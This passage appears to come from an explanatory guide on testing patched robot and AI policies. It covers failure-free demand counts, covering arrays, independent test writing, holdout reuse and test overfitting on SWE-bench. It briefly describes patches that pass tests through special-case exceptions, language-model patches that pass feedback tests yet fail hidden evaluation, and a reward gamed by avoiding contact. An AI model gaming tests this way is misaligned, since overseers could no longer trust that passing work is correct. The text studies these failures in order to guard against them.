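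In their example, an assessor wants to be 99% sure that a program will handle its next 46 demands. If the assessor initially considers every failure rate equally likely, the program must first handle 4,602 demands without a failure. If it fails once, the conservative rule requires 9,229 demands in total. If that failure comes on the 100th demand, a team that restarts its count will finish after 4,702 demands, about half as many.

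A team needs the tests because it can't already be sure its patch is good, though the rule may seem unfair to a patch that is. The rule doesn't assume the worst case either, since a patch can also make a policy less reliable. Salako and Muhammad show that the starting assumption matters even more. Assessors who commit to only a few broad beliefs about the failure rate may need 39,000 to 47,000 failure-free demands to support the same claim.

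### Combinations of factors

Some faults appear only when several conditions coincide. The robot's deliveries vary in five ways, each with two values: time of day, color, label, weight, and whether the corridor is clear or crowded. That makes 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Six tests are enough to cover every pair of values:

| Test | Time | Color | Label | Weight | Corridor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | day | white | office | light | clear |
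| 2 | night | red | lab | heavy | clear |
| 3 | night | red | lab | light | crowded |
| 4 | night | white | office | heavy | clear |
| 5 | day | red | office | light | crowded |
| 6 | day | white | lab | heavy | crowded |

Any two columns of the table contain all four combinations of values. Engineers call such a table a covering array. Of the six tests, test 6 exposes the exception patch, and tests 3 and 4 expose the color-blind patch.

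But the daytime patch passes all six. It fails only at night when color and label disagree, so the fault depends on three factors. In this table, all the night boxes happen to have matching colors and labels. Tests that cover every pair can therefore miss a fault that would misdeliver eight of the 32 combinations, or a quarter of them.

Testing every combination of values for any three factors would expose the failure, because one of those combinations is a red box with an office label at night. Ten tests are enough to cover them all. The team picks a default value for each factor, runs five tests that each change one factor from its default, and runs five more that each change all but one.

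The number of tests saved grows quickly with the number of factors. In *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST, Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010) show 13 tests that cover every combination of values for any three of ten two-valued factors. Testing every combination of all ten would take 1,024 tests. They warn that testing only pairs may miss 10% to 40% of bugs or more. In a NASA database application, 67% of failures could be triggered by a single value, 93% by at most two values together, and 98% by at most three. No failure in the systems they discuss needed more than six.

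Those figures come from conventional software. A neural network's choice may depend on small contributions from thousands of inputs, so there is less reason to expect two or three factors to explain most of its failures. A covering array also includes only the factors that someone suspected. Because its tests are not a random sample of use, passing them all does not put a bound on the failure rate. If the policy fails only some of the time in a given combination, each test also needs repeating.

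### Why someone else should write the tests

Someone who misunderstands a fault may build that misunderstanding into both the patch and its tests. Whoever wrote the color-blind patch thinks color was the whole problem, so they would naturally test it with a red, light box for the office and a white, heavy box for the lab. Color and label conflict in both, and the patched robot delivers both correctly because weight and label happen to agree. Someone who had never seen the patch, and wrote tests from the instruction to take each parcel to the room on its label, would have no reason to keep weight and label matched.

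This is also a reason to write tests from the intended behavior instead of from the program. Tests written that way guided repairs better in the experiment by Smith and colleagues.

Tests hidden from a patch's author are not necessarily independent of the patch. Wu and colleagues point out that if the same language model writes both the patch and the tests, both may rest on the same misreading of the problem, even if the model never sees the tests while repairing the code. They suggest recording where each test came from and who or what decided the right answer, instead of simply labeling the tests "independent."

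The person judging the results should be independent too. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* recommends that researchers write down what counts as success before the run, and that someone who didn't write those criteria score it. It also recommends mixing the runs of different policies so that the scorer doesn't know which policy produced each one.

The survey also warns against judging a policy by the quantity it was trained to maximize. Its example is PhysHOI, which learns to imitate recorded movements with objects. The imitation reward was highest when the hand didn't touch the object, because contact disturbed the recorded movement. The game score in Seaquest is a poor test of a patch for a similar reason.

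### How a held-out set wears out

A test stops being held out once someone changes the patch in response to its result. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) show how misleading a reused test can be. They generated 20,000 examples with 10,000 random attributes each, gave each example one of two labels at random, and held out half. No classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. They then selected attributes that seemed to predict the label in both halves and combined 500 of them into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the held-out half because they had already used that half to choose the attributes.

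Repeated patching can make a test set less reliable in the same way. With 299 random tests, a patch that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing them all. If a team tries ten such patches in turn on the same tests, the chance that at least one passes them all could be as high as 50%.

If the team learns only whether each patch passed the whole set, it can plan for ten attempts by using 528 tests instead of 299, which brings the total risk back to 5%. This works because the team tries again only after hearing "failed," and it learns very little about the tests from that. Dwork and colleagues prove more generally that k bits of feedback can multiply the chance of being misled by at most 2ᵏ. If the team also sees which parcels failed, it gets much more feedback, and an engineer could pass the set by writing an exception for each one.

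They also propose Thresholdout, an algorithm that gets more information from a held-out set before using it up. It compares a result on the working data with the same result on the held-out data. If the two are close, it only confirms that they are. If they differ, it returns the held-out result with random noise added, and it stops answering after too many such differences. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false 63%.

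Limiting feedback doesn't make up for narrow tests, though. Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) ran the 449-task coding experiment that Wu and colleagues describe, and reported it in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*. In one version, they hid the generated tests and told the model only whether its patch had passed. Of the revised patches that then passed, 8 of 14 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 11 of 16 from GPT-4o still failed the benchmark's hidden evaluation. The samples are small, and they come from tasks where the first attempt had failed. But each patch was tested on one reported problem instead of a large random sample of uses, so a wrong patch could pass without luck.

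In another version, the models could revise their patches against the benchmark's own tests for the reported problem. Of the patches that passed, 5.8% from Claude and 11.3% from GPT-4o broke other behavior. These tests were a better check of whether a patch fixed the reported problem, but passing them didn't rule out regressions.

A team can keep a final set of tests that it uses once, after choosing the patch. If the patch fails, the team can keep the tests that exposed the problem as regression tests, but it should draw new ones for the next final check. This is easy in a simulator, but on a road each new test may take hours to arrange.

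### What tests can't establish about a goal

No finite set of tests can show what goal a policy has. For any list of tests, someone could write a policy that behaves as intended on the list and pursues a different goal everywhere else. The exception patch is a crude example.

But a team usually needs to know something narrower. Random tests can bound how often the policy acts against the intended goal in a specified kind of use. Discriminating tests can rule out particular mistaken goals, such as following color or weight. If only five two-valued factors matter and the robot always does the same thing with the same parcel, 32 tests, one for each combination, show whether it acts as intended in every case.

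Testing can't bound a policy's failure rate outside the sampled conditions. Even within them, n episodes without a failure can't rule out failures much rarer than about 3 in n. Showing that a policy fails less than once in a million episodes would take about three million episodes without a failure. Salako and Muhammad note that demonstrating extremely high reliability by testing is often infeasible. Such claims also need other evidence, such as a proof about a short program like the edited one for Pong.

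A robot can also have a low failure rate when its goal is entirely wrong. Suppose color and label disagree on only 0.05% of parcels, and the robot still goes by color every time after a patch. Its failure rate is 0.05%, which meets a target of 0.1%, and it has a 22% chance of passing 2,995 random tests without a failure. A single conflict test, such as a white box with a lab label, would reveal the fault. A team should therefore report the results of its conflict tests separately instead of averaging them into an overall failure rate.
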